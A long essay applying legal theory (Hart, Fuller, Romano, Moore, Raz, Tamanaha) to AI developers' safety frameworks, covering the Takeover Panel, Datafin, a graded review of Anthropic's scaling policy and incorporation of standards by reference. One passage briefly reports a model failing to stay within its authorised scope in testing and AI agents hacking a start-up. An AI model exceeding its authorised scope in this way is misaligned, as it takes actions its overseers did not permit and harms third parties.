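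Hart distinguishes the internal point of view from a feeling of pressure. In his example, a hardened swindler who leaves without paying the rent had an obligation to pay, even though he feels nothing. Hart also allowed that people may accept rules without noble motives, out of long-term self-interest or because they want to do as others do. So a laboratory that follows a safety rule because scandals are expensive may still accept the rule, provided it also uses the rule to judge its own conduct and that of others.

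Some social rules do not impose obligations. People correct each other's grammar, but it would be odd to say that anyone has a duty to avoid "you was". Hart thought people speak of obligations when there is serious social pressure to follow a rule, and when they believe the rule protects something important and recognise that following it may go against the interests of the person who has to. A rule against releasing dangerous models clearly protects something important, and following it can go against a developer's interests. How much pressure developers put on each other to follow such rules is an empirical question.

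### Whether developers share a rule

At stage 2 of the sample clause, six companies have published the same text and a seventh has published nothing. The six texts might match by coincidence, perhaps because each company's lawyers decided separately that the clause would reduce the risk of being sued. In that case, if one company deleted the clause, the others would take note and carry on. But if the six companies have a rule, the others will say that the company that deleted the clause has done wrong, and it will offer them an excuse or a justification. They may also complain about the seventh company. The published texts would be identical in both cases, so the best evidence is how developers react when one of them departs from the clause.

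Some of the strongest evidence that a developer accepts its own standards comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because the model fell short of the company's own safety standards. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. Giving up a launch is the kind of sacrifice that Hart associated with obligations.

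A company that cared only about its own interests might have done the same. OpenAI's agents had hacked a start-up that summer, and another incident could have harmed the company more than a delayed product. OpenAI may still have accepted the standard, since people can accept a rule out of self-interest. The greater limitation is that OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own model, which does not yet make the standard a rule among developers. Its staff may well have a social rule in Hart's full sense, if researchers tell each other that a model which fails the tests must not be released and regard a colleague who tries to release it anyway as being in the wrong.

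The evidence that developers hold each other to common standards is weaker. OpenAI complained about pausing its training without knowing its rivals' standards. It wanted a common standard but did not accuse anyone of breaking one. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, many outsiders accused it of breaking its word. A rule would exist among developers only if they also made such accusations and the accused treated them as needing an answer.

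The provision that lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards after a less careful rival's release suggests that OpenAI does not accept a shared rule. Under the provision, the release is a change in circumstances that affects what OpenAI has to do. This is compatible with accepting a shared rule, because people who believe in queuing may stop when everyone else pushes in. But they also object to the first person who pushes in, and the provision on its own does not require OpenAI to object to anything.

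Developers' conduct has also been uneven, as their delays in opening their systems to testing after Bletchley Park showed. A social rule can survive many breaches, but the group must conform most of the time. Scores for how well companies keep their voluntary commitments measure this part of Hart's test. But high scores could reflect policies that merely coincide, and middling scores could reflect a rule that companies accept but often break. To tell the difference, graders would also have to record what high-scoring companies said to low-scoring ones.

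On this evidence, developers mostly have similar policies, though a rule is perhaps beginning to form. If the rule became firmly established, the seventh company could no longer defend itself by saying that it had promised nothing, as it could in Hobbes's account. For Hart, members of a group can apply its rules to people who reject them, as drivers do when they condemn someone who sees little point in traffic lights. The other developers could say that the seventh company had an obligation, and an observer could report that they accepted a rule imposing one. Whether the company had good reason to go along with them would still be an open question.

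### Rules about rules

A society could in principle live entirely by social rules of this kind, which Hart called primary rules because they tell people what to do. He thought this could work only in a small, close-knit community in a stable environment. The leading AI laboratories might pass for a small community, but their environment is anything but stable. Hart identified three defects in such a society, and a clause that developers had accepted at stage 2 would suffer from each of them:

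- **Uncertainty.** When people disagree about what a rule says, they have no text or person to settle the matter. Developers who had all accepted the clause could still disagree about what counts as capability level H.
- **Slow change.** Customs change only as habits harden or fade. Any company can rewrite its own document overnight, but if control C turned out to be useless, nobody could replace it for the whole industry.
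- **Inefficient enforcement.** Nobody has the power to decide whether someone has broken a rule, so arguments about it, like the one over Anthropic's pledge, can go on indefinitely.

The remedies are what Hart called secondary rules, or rules about the primary ones. Rules of change give someone the power to make and repeal rules, and rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide whether someone has broken a rule. People use a rule of recognition to tell which rules belong to the system. Hart thought this combination of primary and secondary rules was the key to understanding law.

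Under the simplest kind of rule of recognition, the rules might be those on a list carved on a public monument. The carving matters less than whether people then treat the list as the proper way to settle doubts about what the rules are. AI companies have published a great deal of text, but publication alone does not make others treat it this way.

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart showed how the rule of recognition works in a modern state by tracing the validity of an Oxfordshire County Council by-law. The by-law is valid because the council made it under a minister's order, the order is valid because the minister made it under a statute, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. Nothing further validates the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law, just as nothing makes the standard metre bar in Paris correct. English courts and officials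 simply use this rule, and anyone can check that they do.

Hart concluded that a legal system exists when two conditions hold. People must generally obey the rules that pass its tests for valid law, and its officials must accept its rules of recognition, change and adjudication as common standards for their work. Ordinary citizens can obey out of fear or inertia and need not know what the tests are. Hart conceded that a society in which only officials accepted the tests might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but thought it could still have a legal system. Officials must do more than obey, because if each judge applied Acts of Parliament as a personal policy and saw nothing wrong with colleagues who ignored them, there would no longer be a single system.

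By this test, the sample clause is not law in Britain or the United States at any of its first three stages, because judges there do not treat publication by a company, agreement among companies or adoption by a standards body as enough to make a rule law. Hobbes reached the same result but derived it from the nature of law, whereas for Hart it depends on what officials accept, which can change.

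### An industry with its own test

The industry might also develop its own rule of recognition without help from judges. Hart considered a similar possibility for international law in chapter 10 of *The Concept of Law*. States have no common legislature, and international courts have only limited power over them. Green, in *The Precarious Rationality of International Law*, quotes Hart's finding that there was "no basic rule providing general criteria of validity" for international rules. Hart thought that these rules formed a set and not a system, because each rule binds through states' acceptance of it and not by passing a general test.

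Hart thought that rules could bind without the hierarchy of a domestic legal system, as *What Makes Law Law?* (2014) explains. He also saw no point in inventing a master rule for international law. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, had suggested that international law rests on a basic norm that states should behave as they have customarily behaved. Hart called this a "useless reduplication" of the fact that states accept certain rules. *International Law*, a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, objects that Kelsen's norm was never meant to report how states behave, and that without such a norm customary international law is a mere set of rules. Hart would have accepted that consequence, but he and his critic disagree about whether the set needs something else to make it binding.

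If Hart was right, developers could have binding rules without any institution to identify them, but they would have to accept each rule separately. A developer that accepted the sample clause would not thereby have accepted next year's clause about a different risk.

Suppose every developer comes to accept whatever the board of an industry forum adopts. The board adopts the sample clause on Monday. On Tuesday an engineer who thinks control C is a waste of money asks whether the clause applies to her laboratory. Her colleague looks up the minutes, finds that the board adopted it by the required majority, and says yes. They have settled the question without asking whether the clause is sensible or whether other laboratories have started following it. If people throughout the industry answer such questions this way, the industry has a simple rule of recognition.

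The forum would also have remedied the other defects if its board could amend the clause and a panel could decide who had broken it. A company that deleted the clause from its own website would not change the forum's rule. But the arrangement would still depend on acceptance. If half the developers stopped treating the board's decisions as standards, nobody could save the forum by citing its constitution, because the constitution would matter only to people who accepted it.

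Some people in the system have to treat the board's decisions as a common standard and criticise departures from it. It would not be enough for each developer to follow the board only because customers prefer companies that do. The people who accept the standard might be panel members, the companies' safety officers or their auditors. Other employees could comply simply to keep their jobs.

Even a forum that met all these conditions would not have made English or American law. A rule is valid only within a particular system, just as a goal can be valid under the rules of football without any court ruling on it. People in the industry use the forum's rule of recognition to identify the forum's rules, while judges use their own test to identify law. A court might still enforce the forum's rules without counting them as law, for instance because the developers had signed a contract.

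### The Takeover Panel

The City of London had something much like this imaginary forum, the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers. The Panel wrote and administered the City Code, which sets out how companies must behave when they bid for control of other companies. In *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), the Court of Appeal had to decide what kind of body the Panel was. Sir John Donaldson, the presiding judge, remarked that it worked "without visible means of legal support". It was an unincorporated association of about twelve people. Eleven bodies, including the Stock Exchange and the associations of insurers and pension funds, appointed members, and the Bank of England appointed the chairman and deputy chairman. The Panel had no statutory powers and no contract with the people whose bids it regulated.

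The introduction to the Code stated that it did not have the force of law. It also warned that people who did not follow the Code could not expect to enjoy the facilities of the securities markets, and the City's institutions could enforce this warning. Under the Stock Exchange's rules of 1984, a breach of the Code could count as misconduct, for which the Exchange could expel a member, and the member could not reopen the Panel's finding. The Exchange could also refuse to list a company's shares. The government supported the Code by leaving detailed provisions on takeovers out of its own rules for securities dealers. The Department of Trade and Industry explained in December 1983 that it had done so because it thought it better to rely on the Code.

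Hart's secondary rules are easy to find in the Panel's system. Donaldson described the Panel as the legislator for takeovers, the court that interpreted its legislation and the court that penalised breaches. Appeals went to a further committee. A banker could tell whether a rule was part of the Code by finding out whether the Panel had adopted it. Lord Justice Nicholls found that the bodies represented on the Panel shared an understanding that they would take all proper steps open to them to see that people observed the Code and the Panel's rulings. This is close to Hart's requirement that officials accept common standards, whereas bidders from outside the City only had to obey them.

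The dispute arose after Norton Opax made an offer for McCorquodale, a printing company, and Datafin, a company formed by some of McCorquodale's managers, made a competing one. Datafin's final offer was 315 pence a share in cash. Immediately afterwards, the Kuwait Investment Office bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at 315.5 pence and committed them to Norton Opax's bid. As an underwriter of that bid, the investment office stood to earn about £350,000 if it succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. The Code restricted what a bidder's allies could pay for shares, so Datafin complained that the investment office and Norton Opax were secretly acting together. The Panel heard evidence, found no agreement between them and dismissed the complaint. Datafin then asked the courts to review that decision.

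The Panel's lawyers argued that the courts had no power to review the Panel, because judges could review only bodies that got their powers from legislation or the Crown's prerogative, and the Panel relied on its members' consent. They also warned that bidders would use lawsuits to delay rival bids.

The judges disagreed. Lord Justice Lloyd held that courts could consider the nature of what a body did as well as the source of its power. The Panel regulated people who had no choice but to use the market, and he observed that "The City is not a club which one can join or not at will." Donaldson stressed that the government had built the Panel into its own system of regulation. He excluded bodies whose only source of power was the consent of those they regulated.

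The judges held that they could review the Panel's decision but refused to overturn it. Donaldson told everyone involved to treat the Panel's rulings as valid and binding until a court set them aside. He expected courts to let takeovers run their course and correct any errors afterwards, usually by declaring the law for future cases.

The court called rulings under the Code binding, but it did not hold that the Code had become law. It subjected the Panel to public law, which required the Panel to act fairly and reasonably and to avoid legal errors. These duties limited the Panel's power but did not turn every rule in the Code into a rule of English law. The Panel could still have repealed a rule without asking Parliament, and the judges would not have objected as long as it did so properly.

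In the later case of *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*, the Court of Appeal noted that the Panel had to determine its own terms of reference because it lacked a statutory base. In Hart's terms, questions about validity ended with the City's own practice. Unlike a by-law, which can be traced to an Act of Parliament, the Code could be traced only to the fact that people in the City accepted what the Panel adopted.

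Parliament changed this with the Companies Act 2006, passed partly to implement a European directive on takeovers. The Act gave the Panel power to make rules, demand documents and ask a court to enforce its requirements. The Panel's rulings are now legally binding within limits set by its rules, though breaking a rule does not entitle a rival bidder to sue for breach of statutory duty. The Panel still writes the Code and rules on bids, but a judge can now trace a bidder's duty to follow the Code back to the Act, and the Act's authority to the test that English judges already accept.

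Bidders had obeyed the Code for decades before that, so a private body can run an effective system of rules without statutory powers. But the Panel had advantages that AI developers lack. Its members agreed on one code and one body to interpret it, and institutions that bidders could not avoid were ready to punish bidders who broke it. Donaldson said "self-regulation" can mean that people each choose to live by certain principles, or that a group uses its collective power to make "themselves and others" comply. The Panel practised the second, much more forceful kind, while AI companies with separate safety frameworks mostly practise the first.

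An AI panel could acquire similar force if the few companies that rent out very large computing clusters refused to serve any developer the panel found in breach of the sample clause. The seventh company would then be in much the same position as a bidder from outside the City. If the British government also declined to legislate because it was relying on this panel, the company would have a good argument under Datafin that the courts should hear its complaints. The argument would be weaker if the panel regulated only companies that had signed up to it. It is also hard to say exactly how much government involvement is enough. *Datafin Redux*, a discussion by Administrative Law Matters, quotes a later judgment in which the court conceded that looking for a "public element" in a body's work was a very broad test, "not to say question-begging".

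### Who counts as an official

Hart's theory is open to the objection that it is circular, because we identify the law by looking at which rules officials accept, and we identify officials by looking for the people whom the law appoints as judges and regulators. Hart himself wrote in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that the concept of an official needs explaining in terms of primary and secondary rules.

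We can often pick out the officials without first knowing the law, by watching what people do, and this weakens the complaint. Imagine a village whose inhabitants start taking their quarrels to a woman known for her good sense. At first they ask her for advice. After some years they treat her decisions as final and criticise anyone who reopens a case she has closed. She starts keeping a list of the rules she applies, and her successor consults the same list. No earlier law made her a judge. Her office and the village's law developed together, much as something becomes money when enough people accept it because others do.

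This reply shows that the circle is harmless, although it leaves no exact moment at which the woman became an official. Hart was comfortable with that. He compared a legal system to a human being, who is at one stage unborn and at another not yet independent of its mother, and he thought the stages in between were worth studying. It is harder to accept that a criminal gang might satisfy the test in a neighbourhood where everyone takes disputes to its boss. Hart could accept this because he did not mean "legal system" as a term of approval.

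The reply also explains why an industry cannot create officials just by giving people titles. The METR employees who are to assess Anthropic's systems have access because Anthropic agreed to it. If they conclude that the company has broken its own policy, the company may take this seriously, but an agreement about access does not make their conclusion final. They would begin to resemble officials if developers generally treated their findings as settling the question, including developers who had lost the argument. Firms in the City treated the Takeover Panel's rulings this way well before Parliament gave the Panel any powers.

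### Judges who disagree about the tests

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different objection to Hart's theory. If a rule of recognition exists only because judges share it, they ought to agree about the tests of law, and Dworkin argued that they often don't. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case about a young man who had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills did not mention murderers. Most of the judges held that he could not inherit, because the law does not let people profit from their own wrongs. The dissenting judges thought the law required them to apply the statute as the legislature had written it. All the judges knew the facts and had read the statute, but they disagreed about what besides a statute's words helps to determine what the law is.

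Hart had already conceded in *The Foundations of a Legal System* that questions about the content of a rule of recognition, and sometimes even its existence, may lack a clear answer. He could add that the New York judges agreed on a great deal. They all accepted that the legislature's statute was law and that a newspaper's opinion of the case was not. A test can be uncertain in some cases and still settle most questions. When it doesn't settle a question, judges have to choose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's view that courts must then balance competing interests in the light of the circumstances.

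Dworkin replied that judges do not describe their work this way. They argue about what the law already requires, and a judge who admitted to making new law would alarm the losing side. Datafin gives some support to both Hart and Dworkin. Lord Justice Lloyd denied that the court was extending the law when it decided to review the Panel, which is the kind of statement Dworkin had in mind. But Lloyd added that an extension would not have troubled him, because the remedies judges used had always been flexible.

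Lloyd's denial is compatible with Hart's theory if judges change the tests without meaning to. Gardner gives this reading in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, where the rule of recognition is a custom that officials, mainly judges, make through many separate acts. They think they are applying it, but in doing so they "gradually and accidentally develop it". Each judge may then sincerely report that the law has stayed the same, although the test has changed by the end of the century. This explains slow change better than it explains the New York case, where the judges knew they disagreed and each side thought the other had made a mistake about the law.

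For most safety frameworks the dispute between Hart and Dworkin makes no difference, because neither side thinks a company can make law for its rivals by publishing a document. It matters when a developer has ignored the sample clause and hurt someone in a country where no statute or earlier decision settles whether that was unlawful. If Hart was right, the law had a gap when the developer acted, and the judge fills it by making new law and applying it retroactively. If Dworkin was right, the principles behind earlier decisions may already have given the developer a legal duty to take such precautions. Its lawyers could have been wrong to advise that it was free to ignore the clause, even though no judge had yet said otherwise.

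## Whether private rules can be law without the state

Judges in Britain and the United States would not count the rules of an industry forum as law, even if the forum had a board to make them and a panel to apply them. Some theorists think such rules could still be law, because they see the state as only the most powerful of many groups that govern people by rules.

### Fuller's eight requirements

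The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules", as quoted on his estate's website. The definition describes an activity that people can do well or badly, and it doesn't specify who has to do it. A parliament and a golf club with a dress code both govern people's conduct by rules. Fuller therefore accepted that several legal systems could govern the same people at once.

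To show how the activity can go wrong, Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, told a story about a king called Rex (a different Rex from Hart's). Rex wants to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways:

1. He decides disputes one by one, without any general rules.
2. He writes a code but keeps it secret.
3. He makes rules for things people have already done.
4. He publishes a code that nobody can understand.
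5. He clears up the wording, and the rules turn out to contradict each other.
6. He demands the impossible, for instance by making it a crime to faint in his presence.
7. He amends the code so often that nobody can keep up.
8. He finally gets the code right, and then ignores it when he decides cases.

Fuller's requirements are the reverse of these failures. Rules should be general, published, not retroactive, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should act as the rules say. He thought that a ruler who failed completely on any one of these would have made no law at all. Short of that, the requirements are mostly ideals that rule-makers can meet to varying degrees. *The Morality of Law* compares duties to the rules of grammar and ideals to a critic's advice on writing well, a comparison it takes from Adam Smith. So a company's rules could be law to some degree,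 depending on how closely they meet the requirements.

### Romano's institutions and Moore's dress trade

About a century ago, the Italian jurist Santi Romano gave a broader account, in which any organised group has law, whatever the quality of its rules. Routledge's page for *The Legal Order*, the English edition of his book, lists a family, a factory, a church and an illegal organisation among his examples. Croce (2020) explains that Romano saw the state as just one form that law happens to take.

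On this account, a company with a board and procedures has a legal order, and its safety framework is part of it. A standards body has one too. But companies that merely publish the same clause, as at stage 2, have not formed an organisation and so share no legal order. Romano also recognised that one legal order may reject another. A smuggling ring has law in his sense, even though the state treats the ring as illegal.

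In *Law and Social Change*, the anthropologist Moore (1973) looked for binding rules even where people have no common organisation. She studied what she called semi-autonomous social fields, settings where people can make rules and get each other to comply but which are also open to rules and pressure from outside.

One of her examples is the trade in expensive dresses in New York. Firms called jobbers designed the dresses and sold them to shops, and contractors sewed them. A union contract fixed wages and hours, but a design sold only for a short time, so contractors and their workers regularly broke the contract when orders came in. The union's agent deliberately overlooked these breaches. In return, the contractor gave him whiskey at Christmas and made his wife dresses that would have cost $300 each in a shop. Nobody could have sued for these presents, but a contractor who stopped giving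 them would have gone out of business.

Moore did no fieldwork in the trade and relied on an informant and some books, so the details may not be typical. But the example shows how people can enforce rules by controlling who gets work, and why she called such fields only semi-autonomous. The agent's tolerance was rewarded with a dress because he could have enforced the contract, and labour law had helped give the union that power.

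Her fieldwork among the Chagga, who farm on Mount Kilimanjaro, is better evidence that local rules can withstand a statute. In 1963 the government abolished private ownership of land. Most families went on using and inheriting their plots, and anyone who wanted to sell an empty plot could put up a small building and sell that. Farmers depended on relatives and neighbours for loans, land and witnesses in court, so they had strong reasons to follow local custom.

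For AI, Moore's work suggests looking beyond the published text. A safety framework might resemble the union contract, while the working rules might be what engineers and managers actually do in the week before a launch. To tell whether the framework governs anything, outsiders would also need to know who could punish a breach, for instance by refusing to supply chips.

### Anthropic's policy against the eight requirements

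Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of Fuller's requirements because its history is well documented. The grades below are for version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Requirement | Relevant terms of the policy | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| General | The commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models as a class, not one named model. | Good |
| Published | Anthropic undertakes to publish each version "prior to or on its effective date". | Good |
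| Prospective | Each version has an effective date and applies from then on, although it can catch a model already in training. | Fairly good |
| Clear | One delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". | Poor |
| Consistent | The two commitments to delay cover different situations, and neither forbids what the other requires. | Good |
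| Possible to obey | If Anthropic cannot match its competitors' safeguards in the situation where it has promised to, it must delay until it can. A company can always delay. | Good |
| Stable | This is the ninth version in under three years. It came four and a half months after version 3.0. | Poor |
| Followed by officials | Anthropic decides whether the conditions for delay exist. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports. | Uncertain |

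The policy does well on the requirements that a careful drafter can meet alone. It is weaker on clarity and stability, which makes the last requirement hard to assess. Anthropic would keep a promise to "strongly consider" pausing the release of a dangerous model whether it paused the release or considered a pause and decided against one. No outsider could show that the company had broken such a rule, so a good record of following it would mean little.

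Whether a company passes also depends on how the last requirement is worded. Fuller asked whether official action matches the declared rule, while *Declaring Law* (2025) restates his question as whether officials apply rules consistently with their purpose. A company that met the terms of its framework by defining a dangerous capability very narrowly might pass Fuller's test but would fail the restated one.

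Other self-written frameworks are likely to have the same weaknesses. OpenAI also revises its framework as its models improve, and critics have complained of vague commitments. Both the revisions and the vagueness are understandable, since companies are writing rules for models that don't exist yet. A precise threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company that has fixed it firmly will then be stuck with it, so making a framework clearer can make it less stable.

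Companies could still fix much of this. Anthropic could say how many months ahead it must be to have a significant lead, and what evidence would show whether it has one. It could give 90 days' notice of any amendment that weakens a safeguard, and keep each model under the version of its framework in force when the model's training began. A company that found a serious error in its framework could tighten its safeguards at once, because the notice period would apply only to weakening them.

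The last requirement is harder for a company to meet on its own. It could promise 90 days' notice and then ignore the promise, or amend the promise first. Hobbes argued that whoever is bound only to himself can release himself. For Fuller, this defect would be a matter of degree, since a board that usually follows its own procedures comes closer to governing by rules than one that rewrites them before every launch. But someone other than the board has to be able to find a breach and make that finding binding.

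### Good rules for bad purposes

Hart reviewed Fuller's book in 1965 and objected to the claim that the eight requirements were a kind of morality. He thought they were principles for making rules efficiently, whatever the rules are for. Poisoning has such principles too, he pointed out, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, but nobody would call them the morality of poisoning.

The objection applies to AI, where a company's rule could meet all eight requirements without protecting anyone. Suppose a laboratory announces that no model may be released until the marketing department has approved its name. The rule is general, public and clear, the staff can easily obey it, and the company never changes it or makes an exception.

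Fuller had anticipated part of this, writing that even a legal system with evil aims needs the same virtues. He also answered Hart in the revised edition, as the legal philosopher David Luban recounts. Fuller argued that the requirements are moral because a ruler who meets them treats people as able to understand rules and answer for their own conduct. Secret and retroactive rules give people no chance to do either. He also doubted that governments with wicked aims would meet the requirements for long, since rules that everyone can read make such aims harder to hide.

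This is a good answer on behalf of the people who have to follow the rules. An employer that dismisses an engineer under a rule nobody told her about does her an injustice, whatever the rule's purpose. But the people most at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outside the company and follow none of its rules. A framework can treat every employee fairly and still leave a hospital's computers open to attack. So Hart's objection is stronger against safety frameworks than against ordinary statutes, and a high score on Fuller's requirements is no evidence that a framework's safeguards are adequate.

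### If every club has law

The other main objection is that these accounts find law almost everywhere. It arose in a debate about legal pluralism, which Merry (1988), in *Legal Pluralism*, described as the coexistence of two or more legal systems in the same social field. John Griffiths, one of its leading advocates, attacked what he called legal centralism, the view that law "is and should be the law of the state" (quoted in Woodman). He instead defined law as the way a semi-autonomous social field regulates itself.

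The American legal scholar Brian Tamanaha thinks that this is far too broad. His *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations* points out that Griffiths had to conclude that all social control is more or less legal, and that another pluralist, Paul Berman, found law in the way strangers wait in line. Merry had already asked, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" Families and universities have rules too, and if all of these count as law, then calling a safety framework "law" does not distinguish it from a household rule.

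Griffiths eventually agreed, writing in 2006 that sociologists would do better to abandon the word "law" in their theories and that "legal pluralism" should become "normative pluralism". He gave up the label but kept his observation that many groups regulate themselves. Moore, who had never adopted the label, thought one could sensibly study all binding rules together, but that it was often important to keep track of who made them and who enforced them.

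Tamanaha proposes calling law whatever people in the relevant setting conventionally recognise as law. People recognise the law of Massachusetts as law, for example, but regard Harvard's internal rules as only university rules. He calls private standards "law-like" and studies how they interact with law. By his test, safety frameworks are clearly not law, because even the companies that write them call them policies or frameworks.

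Tamanaha doesn't restrict law to the state. As an assistant attorney general in Yap, Micronesia, in the 1980s, he saw customary law handle many matters, often better than the state's courts did. In *Scientific Versus Folk Legal Pluralism* (2021), he regrets the "obnoxious" tone of his earlier attack on legal pluralism, which had led readers to think he rejected non-state law altogether.

Defenders of a broad definition can point to Fuller's, which is narrower than Griffiths's. It requires a sustained effort to govern by rules, so it excludes people waiting for a bus, but it still includes the golf club. Von Benda-Beckmann's *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* argues that the debate has concentrated on the link between law and the state and neglected other parts of the definition. One could call many kinds of rules law and then sort them by who can change them or how people enforce them. Tamanaha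 could answer that the word "regulation" already covers all these rules without suggesting that a court would apply them.

Tamanaha faces a more serious difficulty in deciding whose convention should count. British colonists treated Australia as having no law when they arrived, which helped them take Aboriginal land. Tamanaha uses this case against Ralf Michaels, who argues that a legal system is law only in relation to other systems that recognise it. If that were right, the colonists' refusal to recognise Aboriginal law would have settled whether it was law for them. Tamanaha can say that Aboriginal communities recognised their own law, whatever the British thought. But he then has to explain why the insiders' view should decide the question, and whether it still would if an industry began calling its code "law" to impress regulators.

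Tamanaha's argument is stronger for safety frameworks, because Fuller's requirements are just as useful for criticising a company's rules if we call those rules a policy rather than law.

### What depends on the word

Suppose a laboratory ignores the sample clause and releases a model that has reached capability level H without control C. Criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is harmed. If the patient's lawyer persuades the judge that Romano was right and the laboratory has its own legal order, the patient gains nothing. As Tamanaha observes, judges ask which rules their own legal system tells them to apply and how much weight to give them, and rarely ask what law is in general. The patient needs a rule that the judge's legal system says to apply, and whether one exists depends on the state's law.

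An employee has to follow the framework because her employer tells her to, even if philosophers would not call it law. It matters more to her whether the framework meets Fuller's requirements. If the company changes the release rules in the morning and disciplines her in the afternoon for following the old ones, she has good reason to complain of unfairness, even in a country where she has no legal claim.

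A developer has most to fear from whoever can cut off its access to services. Facebook and Twitter banned Donald Trump in 2021 for breaking their terms of service, and the bans took effect without anyone having to decide whether those terms were law. A cloud provider that refused to serve developers who ignored the sample clause would have similar power over them. A developer would want to know who could amend the clause and whether it could appeal, and it could not learn either from the clause being called "law".

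Calling private rules "law" can still mislead people. A manager who hears that a release is "lawful" under the company's framework may stop asking whether the state forbids it. That is a mistake even under Romano's theory, because two legal orders can judge the same act differently, and the state's courts will apply state law.

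## Rules that are law and rules that law enforces

Judges regularly enforce rules that their own legal system did not make. An English judge deciding whether a couple who wed in Kraków are married will apply Polish law. If a chess club expels a member without the hearing required by its rules, a court may order the club to take him back. Both rulings are binding, but they do not make Poland's marriage statute or the club's rules part of English law.

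The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, used cases of this kind to ask which rules belong to a legal system. Hart's rule of recognition identifies the rules that judges have to apply. But English judges sometimes have to apply the Polish statute too, so Raz needed a further criterion to exclude it from English law. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and *The Authority of Law* (1979), he described legal systems as "open", meaning that one of their functions is to give binding force to rules from elsewhere.

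### Why judges apply a rule

Raz distinguished a legal system's own rules from those it merely enforces by the reason judges have for applying them. He thought a system merely enforces a rule in two situations. In the first, the rule belongs to another system that the people involved already live under, and judges apply it out of respect for how that community runs its affairs, whether or not the judges would have chosen the rule themselves. In the second, people have made the rule for themselves, as in a contract, using a power the law gave them to arrange their affairs as they wished. A rule that judges must apply for any other reason is one of the system's own.

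The result of this test at stage 4 of the sample clause depends on how the law refers to the clause. Suppose a cloud company writes the clause into its contracts and sues a developer that released a model at capability level H without control C. The court enforces the clause because the developer agreed to it, and the two companies could still agree to delete it, so the court is giving effect to a private rule. Now suppose a legislature forbids every developer to release a model in breach of the clause. The clause is then the legal system's own rule, even though a committee wrote it, because the legislators are using its wording to protect the public rather than to uphold a private arrangement.

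Law can also refer to something outside itself without enforcing any rule. For example, a lease may tie the rent to a consumer price index, which is not a rule that anyone can obey or disobey.

Not everyone accepts that contracts are outside the law. Hans Kelsen thought that a contract creates legal norms just as a statute does, only for fewer people, and under the French civil code a lawful contract takes the place of law for those who made it. The disagreement makes little difference to the cloud company and its customer, since the court will enforce the clause either way. Raz's distinction matters more to other people, because a developer that never signed the contract owes nothing under it, and the legislature has taken no position on whether control C is any good.

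### One edition or every later one

Legislators usually borrow a standard through incorporation by reference, which means they name the document instead of copying it. They must then decide which edition they mean.

Suppose control C requires two independent teams to test a model's safeguards, and the standards body cuts this to one team in its 2027 edition. If the statute names the 2026 edition, developers still need two teams, and a developer that uses only one, as the new edition allows, breaks the law. If the statute refers to the standard "as amended from time to time", one team is enough as soon as the new edition takes effect, without a vote by legislators. If it does neither, a judge will have to work out what the legislators meant.

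A fixed reference keeps the decision with the legislature, but the law may fall behind. Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* for governing AI mainly through private standards, but concede that detailed specifications are prone to go out of date when a technology moves fast. The specialists can correct their own document within months, but the legal duty will stay wrong until the legislature updates the reference.

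A reference to later editions solves that problem by giving the standards body a share of the legislature's power. One could trace the authority of the 2027 edition back to the statute, much as Hart traced the Oxfordshire by-law back to an Act of Parliament. So by Raz's test, the new edition would also be the system's own law. Constitutions, however, limit how much of this power a legislature may delegate.

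### American courts and superseded editions

American courts have dealt with fixed references mainly in copyright disputes. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legal materials online, for posting hundreds of their standards. One of these, NFPA 10, covers portable fire extinguishers and calls for monthly inspections. A federal regulation requires shipyard operators to follow NFPA 10 but gives only the standard's name, not its text. The Code of Federal Regulations contains more than 27,000 such references.

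The judges held that posting the incorporated standards without charge was fair use, an exception to copyright for purposes such as teaching and research. In their view, the organisations published the standards to recommend good practice, while Public.Resource.Org published the same words to inform people of the law. The history of the standards supports this distinction. Newer recommendations had superseded all 217 standards that the lower court examined, but most of the 217 were still law, so a shipyard that kept only the latest edition could not be sure it was complying with the regulation.

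These standards are American law by Raz's test, because the agencies that adopted them were not deferring to an arrangement among makers of fire extinguishers, and the makers cannot release a shipyard from its duty by revising the text. The D.C. Circuit reached the same result from the federal statute on publishing rules, under which text that an agency has validly incorporated counts as published and has the force of law.

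The standards organisations argued for a narrower rule, under which people may copy only the parts of a standard that they need to know their duties, and not test procedures or background material. One regulation makes veterans' cemeteries comply with the relevant parts of NFPA 101, a standard that also covers houses and schools. It seems odd for a regulation about cemeteries to give the passages on schools the force of law, since it requires nobody at a school or a cemetery to follow them. The judges replied that such passages help people interpret the parts that do impose duties, much as courts consult the statement of purpose in a statute. On this view, a text can be part of the law even if it imposes no duties itself.

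The Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026) extended this reasoning to a for-profit company and to standards that the law adopts only indirectly. Philadelphia has adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which a private council wrote, as its building code. That code requires steel pipe piles to meet the material requirements of another private document, ASTM A252, which allows a pile's wall to be at most 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness. Philadelphia builders must therefore follow a limit that appears in neither the city's ordinance nor the code it names. Tushnet (2024), in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law*, notes that a violation can cost up to $300 a day.

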